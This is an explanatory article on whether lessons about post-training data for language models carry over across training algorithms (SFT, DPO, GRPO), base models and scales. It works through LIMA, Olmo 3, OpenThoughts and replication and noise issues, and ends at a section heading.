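# Are data lessons in alignment research robust across training algorithms and model scales?

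## What a data lesson is and how one is tested

Developers train an AI assistant in two rounds. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. It learns to do these things in the second round, post-training, from far smaller datasets that developers choose or write for the purpose. Much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, is about post-training, and a good part of that research is about the data.

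A data lesson is a claim that one kind of post-training data gives better models than another. The most familiar is that quality matters more than quantity. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits this lesson with starting a line of work on picking small, good subsets out of large datasets. The best-known case is LIMA, a model trained in 2023 on a thousand carefully chosen examples. Nobody can afford to try every dataset on every model, so data lessons save money if they hold outside the experiments that produced them.

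### From base model to assistant

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and checkpoints for every stage of one path from base model to assistant. They pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), then post-trained in three steps: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference optimization, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tülu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR and an open recipe that uses all three steps. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model that went through the same steps, largely on Olmo 3's data.

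| Training method | One training item | Olmo 3 Think 7B | Instella-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A prompt and a response to imitate | 2,268,468 examples | about 2.9 million examples |
| Preference optimization (DPO) | A prompt, a better response and a worse one | 200,000 pairs | 150,000 pairs |
| RLVR | A prompt and a way to check the answer | 104,869 prompts | 29,800 prompts |

SFT is the simplest of the three. Training raises the probability that the model, given a prompt, assigns to each successive token of the example response. Every token carries the same weight, so training reinforces mistakes in the example as much as the correct parts.

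Preference optimization starts from comparisons. The older way of using them took two stages: developers trained a separate reward model to predict which response people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to push the assistant toward responses with high predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the pairs can pursue the same objective. For one prompt with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the DPO loss is

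$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad g(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$ after reading the prompt, and $p_0(y)$ is the probability from a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it was after SFT. The formula takes the change in the preferred response's log probability since training began, subtracts the same quantity for the rejected response, and multiplies the difference by $\beta$, a constant that governs how far the model may drift from the reference. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that number. At the start both ratios equal 1, so the difference is zero and every pair has a loss of about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the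 rejected one, and pairs that the model still orders wrongly have the largest effect on the weights.

RLVR needs no example responses at all. The model makes several attempts at a prompt, and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running code against tests. (The Olmo 3 prompts stretch the definition: about 21,000 of them are chat prompts, for which another language model does the grading.) A common algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced with a reward model in the place of the automatic check. Its central quantity is the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$:

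$$\text{advantage}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward $\bar{r}$, all divided by $s$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely. For example, if the model tries a problem eight times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and two attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one succeeds, it gets about +2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

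*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation biases training toward questions the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong, because their standard deviation is small. Ettinger and colleagues left the division out for this reason, and discarded groups with identical rewards. Two projects that both report using GRPO may therefore weight the same prompts differently.

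The three methods also differ in where the training text comes from. An SFT dataset is a fixed file. In RLVR, the file holds only prompts and the current model writes the responses during training, so two models trained on the same dataset see different text. The choice of prompts can also depend on the model. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the developers had the model try each prompt eight times before training and removed those it solved more than 62.5% of the time, a rule that would have removed more prompts for a stronger model.

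### Quantity, diversity, quality and filtering

Most data lessons are about a few properties of a dataset, and the everyday words for them hide some choices.

The quantity of data depends on what one counts. Roughly a third of the Olmo 3 SFT examples, about 753,000, come from a collection of mathematics problems in which each problem appears 16 times with different worked solutions. This part of the dataset is large if one counts examples, but middling if one counts the roughly 47,000 distinct problems.

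Diversity is how much a dataset covers and how little it repeats. Quality is how correct or free of noise its examples are for the task at hand. Both definitions follow *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024), which catalogues many measures of each and concludes that no single measure works everywhere. One common measure of quality scores each worked solution 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise, then averages the scores over the dataset. This measure does not detect bad reasoning that leads to a right answer. Quality is also commonly defined as performance on a downstream benchmark, but that makes "quality data gives better scores" true by definition, so no experiment could count against it. A lesson about quality therefore needs a measure that can be applied before training the model.

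Filtering removes examples from a data pool by some rule, which always lowers quantity and can also change quality and diversity. Ettinger and colleagues filtered out unfinished chains of reasoning, excessive repetition and responses that failed correctness checks, among other things. They also capped how often any one fictional character could appear in their chat prompts, after finding one character 1,284 times in a set of about 58,000. The cap raises diversity, while the correctness checks raise quality but may well lower diversity if hard problems fail them most often. An improvement after filtering can therefore have several causes, so a fair test compares the filtered set with a random sample of the same size.

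### The claim written out

A data lesson, in full, is an inequality:

$$\text{score}(A;\ \text{model, method, settings, benchmark}) > \text{score}(B;\ \text{the same})$$

A data lesson is a claim that dataset A beats dataset B. To test it, researchers train the same base model on each dataset, with the same method and settings, and compare the results on the same benchmark. Settings are choices within a method, such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) or the number of epochs (passes through the data). A single experiment supports the claim only for one combination of base model, method, settings and benchmark, but people usually remember the lesson without those conditions.

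*Instella-MoE Technical Report* provides a clean example. It compares two ways of choosing 512,000 further SFT examples from the same pool for the same partly trained model. One picks examples at random, and the other looks up examples that address mistakes the model had made on a separate set of questions. The second method raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 72.85 to 74.37. It gained 4.8 points on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but lost about half a point on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The lesson is therefore about the average, and the result gives no reason to use the method for AIME 2024 alone.

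The other conditions, such as the training method, matter as much. Ettinger and colleagues found that responses from Qwen3 32B, a capable open model, were bad training data for SFT but mostly good for DPO. More SFT on these responses made their own model worse. They then used responses from the same source as the preferred half of DPO pairs, with much weaker responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as the rejected half. Training on these pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's scores by 4.5 points on AIME 2025 and 6.1 on a coding benchmark, though it lowered its IFEval score by 3.3.

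Training settings can also distort a test of data. When the Instella-MoE developers first applied DPO to those Olmo 3 pairs, accuracy fell below that of the SFT model. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and a load-balancing mechanism was still spreading tokens evenly among them. Turning balancing off reduced the share of tokens whose top-choice sub-network changed from 54% to 5%, and DPO then helped. The same recipe had caused no such loss on a model without sub-networks. Anyone who stopped after the first run could have wrongly concluded that the preference data was bad.

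When two datasets differ in size, "the same settings" can mean the same number of epochs or the same number of updates, but not both. If A has 1,000 examples and B has 50,000, training for three epochs on each gives B fifty times as many updates. Equalizing the updates requires fifty times as many passes over A as over B.

### Running it again and changing something

Researchers use "replication" for at least two activities: running the same experiment again to see whether the result was luck, and changing a condition to see how widely the result holds. Papers use different terms for this distinction, so it is safer to say what changed. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) sorts studies by whether the data and the analysis stay the same. It calls work "reproducible" if it keeps both, "replicable" if it changes only the data, "robust" if it changes only the analysis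 and "generalisable" if it changes both. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) separates an exact repeat from a repeat with a new seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) uses "direct replicability", which many people would take to mean an exact repeat, for deliberate changes to the implementation.

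An exact repeat matters because the margins are often small. Ettinger and colleagues scored 14 finished models three times each, and the typical standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), 0.88 on IFEval, 0.54 on AIME 2024 and 0.25 on MATH (another mathematics benchmark). If Instella-MoE's scores are about as noisy, its 4.8-point gain on IFEval is unlikely to be chance, but its 1.4-point gain on GPQA and its small losses on AIME 2024 and MATH could be. These standard deviations include only the variation from scoring the same model repeatedly, and training again with a new seed adds more.

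A software fault can hide the variation between seeds. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared training methods using several seeds each, then discovered a fault in how the software passed seeds to the data-shuffling step. The fault had made the SFT and DPO runs identical across seeds, so the results looked perfectly stable. After it was fixed, DPO at 3 billion parameters had a standard deviation of 2.01 points.

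Changing a condition is a different test, and it works best one condition at a time. Li compared SFT with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, on a set of school mathematics problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO scored 38.7% and SFT 54.4%, but at 7 billion SimPO scored 85.8% and SFT 76.4%. The larger runs also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. To separate the two changes, Li compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters and found almost no difference. Model size is therefore the likelier cause, although Li lacked the hardware for full fine-tuning at 7 billion, which would settle the question.

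The training method is the hardest condition to change on its own, because different methods need data in different forms. Li's SFT runs used reference solutions, while the DPO and SimPO runs used pairs of the model's own answers to the same problems.

### Three ways to fail

Suppose dataset A beats dataset B by ten points on one model, and someone repeats the comparison on a second model. The numbers below are invented.

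| | Dataset A | Dataset B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, the original result | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| Model 2, if the gain shrinks | 72 | 69 | +3 |
| Model 2, if the gain vanishes | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Model 2, if the result flips | 66 | 71 | −5 |

Medical statisticians face the same problem when treatments suit some patients and not others. In *Quint*, Dusseldorp, Doove and van Mechelen (2015) define a quantitative interaction as one where the same treatment is better for everybody but by varying amounts, and a qualitative interaction as one where the better treatment differs between groups. The second kind matters more in the clinic, because only then should doctors treat the groups differently. By the same reasoning, a data lesson becomes harmful to follow when the result flips. If the gain only shrinks, A is still the better choice, at least if it costs no more than B. If A took a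 year of expert writing and B came free from the web, a three-point gain may not justify the expense.

A shrinking difference between datasets can also be an artifact of the test. When both models score near 95%, neither dataset can beat the other by ten points. It is hard to show that a difference has vanished, because a noisy experiment will often miss a real one.

A flip can also depend on the scoring rule. Li's 7-billion-parameter comparison used scoring that was strict about answer format. According to Li, the SFT model would gain 3.9 points under lenient scoring and the SimPO model would lose 4.9. Those changes would put the models at roughly 80.3% and 80.9%, which is close to a tie rather than a flip.

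### What "scale" and "optimizer" refer to

A lesson that "holds at scale" may have been tested in any of three ways. Scale can mean model size, as in Li's runs from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. It can mean the number of training examples, as when the Olmo 3 developers chose their SFT mixture through trials with 100,000 to 200,000 examples, then trained on more than two million. It can also mean the size of the data pool, which matters because keeping 5,000 examples out of 10,000 is much less selective than keeping 5,000 out of ten million. These can vary independently, but developers often change more than one. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to a 32-billion-parameter model. Because time and computing power were limited, they even reused for the larger model the reinforcement learning prompts that had not been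 too easy for the smaller one.

Strictly, an "optimizer" is the rule that turns gradients (the directions in which each weight should move to reduce the loss) into changes to the weights. AdamW is the usual choice. People also use the word loosely for a whole training method, a habit encouraged by names like "direct preference optimization". The update rule and the training method are separate choices. For example, the Instella-MoE developers used GRPO to define what the model should improve and Adam, a close relative of AdamW, to update the weights. Li compared dozens of training methods by changing the loss but used AdamW throughout, so that study tested only one optimizer in the strict sense.

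## Three views on how far data lessons carry

A team may read that dataset A beat dataset B in a paper whose base model, training method or budget differs from its own. Some researchers would tell the team to use A, because they think data affects post-training results more than anything else does. Others would say it depends, because data is only good or bad for a particular model and training run. Still others would question whether A was really better in the first place. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, but the views lead to different decisions.

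### Data lessons carry over

The boldest statement of this view is a blog post about generative models in general, *The "it" in AI models is the dataset* (jbetker, 2023). After almost a year of training such models at OpenAI, jbetker wrote that nearly every large enough model, trained for long enough on the same data, "converges to the same point". On this account, the dataset alone determines a model's behavior, and the architecture, training settings and optimizer affect only how efficiently the model reaches that behavior.

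The argument is weaker for post-training, which often makes only a few passes over a small dataset and so stops far from convergence. An assistant has also learned from all of its base model's pretraining data, so two base models with different pretraining data have different datasets in jbetker's sense. The post doesn't imply that the same thousand extra examples will suit both.

Post-training researchers defend a more modest version. They argue that the choice of data changes scores more than the choice of algorithm does, and that what makes data good, such as accurate preference labels, is a property of the data itself. They conclude that a dataset that performs best in one set-up is a sensible choice in others.

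Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the first premise in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open SFT model, and varied one component of preference training at a time. First they ran DPO on 14 public preference datasets and averaged the scores over six categories of benchmark. The SFT model averaged 56.8. The best dataset, a version of UltraFeedback with separate ratings for different qualities of each response, raised the average to 61.0. The worst, a 2024 set of votes from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare chatbots, lowered it to 51.5, mostly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. Factual knowledge scores barely changed with any of the 14 datasets.

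They then trained on five of the datasets with both DPO and PPO, after cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in the older, two-stage approach, which uses a separate reward model.

| Preference dataset | Average, DPO | Average, PPO | Reasoning, DPO | Reasoning, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
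| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 50.2 | 49.2 |

PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average, while 6.3 points separated the best dataset from the worst under either method. The five datasets also ranked in the same order by average score under both methods, which is decent evidence that a ranking of preference data can hold across methods. But the order wasn't the same for every skill. On reasoning, Nectar ranked last under DPO and second under PPO.

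The remaining components had smaller effects. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the average by 0.6 points, although it added 5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO training lowered the average by 0.4 points. Ivison and colleagues therefore ranked preference data as the most important component, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts.

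It is tempting to go from "data matters more than the algorithm" to "good data stays good", but the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Write the score of dataset $D$ under condition $C$ (a base model, method, settings and benchmark) as

$$\text{score}(D, C) = a_D + b_C + c_{D,C} + \text{noise}$$

where $a_D$ is the dataset's general merit, $b_C$ is how well models do under that condition whatever the data, and $c_{D,C}$ is how well this dataset suits this condition. Now compare two datasets under the same condition:

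$$\text{score}(A, C) - \text{score}(B, C) = (a_A - a_B) + (c_{A,C} - c_{B,C}) + \text{noise}$$

The term $b_C$ cancels, so the size of the algorithm's overall effect doesn't matter to a data lesson. The lesson depends on whether the datasets differ more in general merit than in suitability to the algorithm. In the averages above they do, since switching from DPO to PPO changes the gap between any two datasets by at most 1.1 points. On reasoning, the same switch changes one gap by 6.4 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst datasets under DPO. Li's finding that none of 20 DPO variants significantly beat plain DPO is about $b_C$, so it isn't evidence that datasets keep their order across variants.

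Even the ranking of components may depend on the base model. When Ivison and colleagues repeated part of the work on Llama 3 8B, the extra mathematics and coding prompts cut the average score from 65.8 to 58.9, a far larger effect than they had seen from prompts before. One failed run could explain a drop that large. PPO again beat DPO, by 64.9 to 64.1, though the paper's text states the reverse. The Llama 3 runs did not compare preference datasets, so they can't show whether the best dataset would have stayed the best.

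In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five open preference datasets by running DPO with fixed settings on eight models of roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. TuluDPO gave the highest average score on all eight models. The order of the other datasets was less stable. For example, the ORPO dataset beat UltraFeedback on three models and lost to it on five. TuluDPO is also by far the largest of the five, so its size may explain its lead, although a filtered mixture 30% smaller than TuluDPO beat it on every model.

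### Data lessons are relative

In the notation above, this is the view that $c_{D,C}$ is often as large as the differences in $a_D$. *Instruction Mining* (2023) defines the quality of a dataset $D$ only relative to a base model $M$ and training settings $S$, such as batch size and number of epochs, and writes it as $Q_{D|M,S}$. *Convex Dataset Valuation for Post-Training* (2026) similarly warns that its dataset scores depend on the task, model and metric, and are not a dataset's intrinsic value.

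The fullest argument for SFT comes from Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*. It runs roughly like this:

1. Pretraining on a vast range of text gives a base model broad and robust abilities.
2. SFT uses few examples by comparison, so examples far from what the model would normally write can distort those abilities, causing it to forget things or pick up spurious patterns.
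3. The best response to train on is therefore one that the model already finds likely.
4. Different models find different responses likely, so the best dataset differs from model to model.

Their method, GRAPE, collects several responses to each instruction, computes the probability that the target model gives to each, and trains on the most probable. In a test on coding, mathematics and logic problems, it beat training on responses from the strongest model in the pool, Llama 3.1 405B, by up to 13.8 points. They concluded that fitting the data to the base model should come before finding the responses presumed to be best. However, they had already filtered the newly generated responses by their answers, so the result supports using fit to choose among responses that have passed a check, but not putting fit before correctness. They also didn't train the model on its own outputs, as premise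 3 would suggest, because they expected this to reinforce its biases and stop it from learning anything new.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, offer the analogy that a good college textbook may be of little use to a primary school pupil. They had 20 models write responses to the same instructions and fine-tuned five small base models on those responses. Larger teachers were often worse than smaller ones from the same family. Yet two teachers, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 72B, did well with all five base models, as one would expect if some data is good regardless of which model is trained on it.

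The case for relativity is strongest in RLVR, where part of it is arithmetic. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 150 studies and reports, calls difficulty "base-relative", meaning that one model may never solve a problem that another can learn from and a third always gets right. In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each of eight independent attempts, all eight fail about 92% of the time. For a model with a 50% chance, the rewards differ in more than 99% of groups, so the same problem is far more likely to provide a training signal. No such calculation exists for SFT, where every example changes the weights and the question is whether the change helps.

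### Many data lessons were never established

The third view holds that many published comparisons provide little evidence about whether dataset A beats dataset B, even on the original model, because they lack a strong baseline, settings that are fair to both datasets, or correct labels. On this view, a comparison needs all three to support a data lesson.

Diddee and Ippolito (2024) argue in *Chasing Random* that methods for selecting good training examples should be compared with random selection. Researchers who propose a selection method often show that a model trained on the selected subset beats one trained on the full dataset, but a random subset might do that too. Across more than 60 set-ups, Diddee and Ippolito found no method that consistently beat random samples on every benchmark they used.

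Moon, Seo and Lim (2025) showed in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* that arbitrary choices of training settings can decide which of two datasets appears better. Zhu and Kang (2026) found in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that at least 16% of the supposedly incorrect answers in an influential experiment were correct. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) points out that earlier studies of how to pick data for a target task differed in how they represented examples, measured similarity, selected data and set the budget, so it is hard to tell which choice produced a gain.

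These critics don't claim that data is unimportant. A badly supported lesson can still be true, so a bad experiment is a reason to run a better one.

When dataset A wins on one model and dataset B wins on another, the better dataset may depend on the model, or the two may differ so little that noise decided the results and no lesson was ever established. Repeating both runs with new seeds helps separate these explanations, since a real difference in suitability should reappear. A better test is to predict the winner in advance from some measure of how well a dataset fits a model. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the measure picks the right dataset for models nobody has yet tried, noise is a poor explanation.

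### Mixed positions

Many researchers combine these views. Li and colleagues write that data often matters more than algorithms, which sounds like the carry-over view, but they also write that difficulty depends on the base model. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, complain that "data quality" is underspecified, then look for a measure that works across settings. Their best candidate is the response ratio, the share of an example taken up by the answer. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, found that data had broadly similar effects across base models, though there were clear differences between models.

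Some data lessons can carry over better than others, so this is not a contradiction. In *OpenDataArena*, Cai, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two generations of the Qwen model, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, on the same datasets and compared how the datasets ranked. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. It was 0.90 for mathematics, 0.35 for science, 0.28 for code and −0.32 for general instruction following.

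The mathematics result supports the carry-over view about as strongly as it could. Cai and colleagues explain the negative figure by saying that the newer model had probably already learned what the general datasets teach, but noise may also have contributed. They compared only the leading datasets in each domain, and scores for general instruction following were close together, so small random differences could change the order. A correlation between two models can't separate these explanations without repeated runs.

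The three views' predictions differ most clearly when researchers change only one condition. In the table, A is the dataset that won the original comparison.

| What changes | If data lessons carry over | If data lessons are relative | If the lesson was never established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training settings | A stays ahead wherever both models train properly | The winner can depend on the settings, in a way that repeats with new seeds | A's lead shrinks or disappears once researchers tune the settings for each dataset |
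| Base model | A stays ahead, perhaps by less on a stronger model | The winner changes, and a measure of fit predicts how | The winner changes without a pattern, and A does no better than a random sample |
| Training method | Datasets keep their order wherever both methods can use them | Data that helps under one method can hurt under another | A's lead fails to reappear, even under the original method with sound labels and baselines |
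| Model size | Small experiments pick the right dataset for large models | The best data changes as models become more capable | Small experiments mislead because their results were mostly noise |
| Benchmark | A leads on most tests of the skill in question | A leads only on tests that resemble its contents | A's lead depends on one test, judge or scoring rule |

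## Whether a thousand good examples are enough

The idea that a thousand good examples are enough comes mainly from one model. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama base model on 1,000 prompts and responses. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

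Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same Llama model trained on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model.

Alpaca differs from LIMA's data in quality as well as size, so Zhou and colleagues tried to vary one property at a time on a 7-billion-parameter Llama. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. With 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, filtering for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Training on Stack Exchange examples also led to higher grades than training on the same number of wikiHow articles, which are less varied because their prompts are all "how to" questions, but the two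 sources differ in other ways too. Using up to sixteen times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples made no difference to the grades. This is the paper's most direct evidence that quantity doesn't matter, but it comes from one small model trained on data from one website and graded by one AI judge.

A thousand good examples were not enough to make LIMA reliable in longer conversations. None of the examples went beyond one exchange, and the model often lost track in conversations that did. Adding 30 longer conversations, a 3% increase in data, raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%. The difference was large because the original data had no examples of longer conversations.

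### More data helps if it is good

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), five of whom had also worked on LIMA, soon found in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* that quantity could matter. They trained a model on 3,200 human-written examples to infer an instruction from its answer, then had it write an instruction for each of 502,000 passages of web text. A second model scored the resulting pairs, and 41,821 passed the strictest cut-off.

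They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama on growing samples of these pairs, with GPT-4 judging its answers against DaVinci003's. More unfiltered pairs brought no improvement, but more high-scoring pairs kept helping. To compare datasets, they fitted the curve

$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

where $w$ is the percentage of comparisons won and $N$ is the number of examples. The coefficient $\alpha$ was 6.95 for their own data, 2.86 for LIMA's and 0.22 for FLAN v2, a collection of academic language tasks. Doubling the dataset therefore gains about 2.4 times as many points with their data as with LIMA's.

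At 65 billion parameters, their model won 83.7% of comparisons after training on 45,000 examples, while LIMA won 62.7%. The two datasets come from different sources, so that gap can't be attributed entirely to quantity. The rising curve is better evidence of quantity's effect because it compares a dataset with smaller samples of the same data.

LIMA's curve may have stayed flat on the same 7-billion-parameter model because more posts from the same website add little variety, whereas the web passages kept adding new kinds of text. It is also possible that grades from 1 to 6 miss improvements that a head-to-head comparison detects. Neither paper distinguishes between these explanations.

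### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining.
2. Alignment mostly teaches the model which style and format to use with people.
3. A model can learn a style from a few examples.
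4. A small set of examples is therefore enough to align a model.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested these premises on tasks with right and wrong answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasingly large sets of examples for school mathematics, questions that require combining two facts, coding and instruction following.

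The premise about learning style quickly held up. On mathematics and two-fact questions, formatting errors dropped within the first 100 examples and then leveled off. But errors of reasoning continued to fall as the data grew, which is a problem for the premise that alignment is mostly style. Accuracy on all four tasks roughly followed a power law,

$$P = a D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the percentage score, $D$ is the number of examples, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on mathematics, $a$ was 19.47 and $b$ was 7.66. The curve gives about 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500, so stopping at a thousand would have cost 14 points. Ten times as much data multiplies the mathematics score by 1.35, but it multiplies the instruction-following score by only 1.12 when the data is Dolly, a general set of instructions. The formula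 can't hold far beyond the sizes tested. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, it would pass 100% on mathematics at about 30,000 examples.

Raghavendra and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. LIMA's headline results also came from preference comparisons, so they are much better evidence that a thousand examples are enough to set a model's style than that they are enough to teach it to solve problems.

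A fine-tuned model may score better only because it uses old abilities more reliably, without having learned new ones. To test whether fine-tuning can add knowledge, Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended. Fine-tuning on the events raised the base model's accuracy from 12% to 37% on questions that required combining an event with another fact. Fine-tuning can therefore teach facts that the model can use, but a hundred facts are few enough to fit the hypothesis that a model learns "almost" everything in pretraining.

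*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis more precise. It measures how hard a task is by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, where the program can call a pretrained model. In its experiments, pretraining made strong scores possible, but often only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, less than a kilobyte was enough. On this account, pretraining supplies the ability and post-training makes it easy to use. This is easier to defend than the original claim, but it doesn't imply that a thousand examples are enough, because making an ability easy to use could take a lot of data.

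### From style to reasoning

Mathematical reasoning should be a hard test of the lesson, because a model can't solve problems with style alone. Yet two projects in early 2025 got large gains from about a thousand worked solutions. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developers had already post-trained on many other examples.

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on 817 problems chosen from tens of millions, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared training on 1,000 chosen examples with training on the full pool of 59,000. The model trained on the small set scored 50.0% on AIME 2024 and the one trained on the full pool scored 53.3%, while the two were within a point of each other on MATH500 (competition mathematics) and GPQA. Training took 7 GPU-hours on the small set and 394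 on the full pool.

The thousand examples appeared to work almost as well as the full pool, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The 95% confidence interval for the full pool's advantage ran from −13.3 to +20 points, so the other 58,000 examples could have added nothing or helped a lot.

A small final dataset can also take a lot of work to build. Ye and colleagues used several strong models to discard easy problems and write candidate solutions, then examined the solutions by hand. The count of 817 examples is a better guide to the size of the final training run than to the work of producing the data.

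### LIMO against OpenThoughts

Ye and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model on OpenThoughts-114k, a public set of 114,000 reasoning examples, and found that training on LIMO's 817 examples worked better. The OpenThoughts team reported the opposite in *OpenThinker-32B*, its page about the model it trained on its own data.

| Training data | AIME 2024, scored by LIMO's team | AIME 2024, scored by OpenThoughts | MATH500, scored by LIMO's team | MATH500, scored by OpenThoughts |
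|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO (817 examples) | 57.1 | 56.7 | 94.8 | 86.6 |
| OpenThoughts-114k | 50.2 | 66.0 | 80.6 | 90.6 |

Each team found its own dataset better. Both started from the same Qwen model, and their AIME scores for LIMO nearly match, but their scores for the larger dataset of 114,000 examples differ by 16 points. Each team trained its own model on the larger dataset, so different training settings are a plausible cause. Scoring must matter too, because LIMO's MATH500 score differs by 8 points between the two evaluations.

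Even one team can report different scores for the same model. OpenThoughts also tested s1.1, a version of s1 trained on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 instead of Google's Gemini. At first, s1.1 scored 64.7 on AIME 2024, and the model trained on 114,000 examples scored 66.0. In *OpenThinker2-32B*, the team later reported 59.3 and 68.0. The advantage of having 114 times as many examples had grown from 1.3 points to 8.7 without any new training. By comparison, the original s1 had scored 36.0 in the first round, so switching from Gemini's solutions to DeepSeek-R1's raised the score by almost 29 points.

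The case for larger datasets is clearer at a million examples. OpenThinker2-32B, trained on about that many, scored 76.7 on AIME 2024 and 58.7 on AIME 2025. In the same round of tests, s1.1, trained on a thousand, scored 59.3 and 42.7. A thousand examples made the Qwen model a good reasoner, but it scored at least 16 points higher on both tests with a million.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) studied quantity more systematically on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on samples of 316 to 31,600 examples, using the best recipe from each stage of their project, and scores generally rose with sample size. They then built a dataset of 1.2 million examples, which contains only about 75,000 questions because each has 16 answers.

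Factors other than quantity also mattered in their work. Their previous dataset had a million examples, and the new one, only a fifth larger, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2025 score from 38.7 to 53.3. More data also didn't always help. In one test, doubling a mathematics set from 31,600 to 63,200 examples moved the average score from 41.6 to 41.9, a change within the margin of error.

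### Repeating a small set or adding new examples

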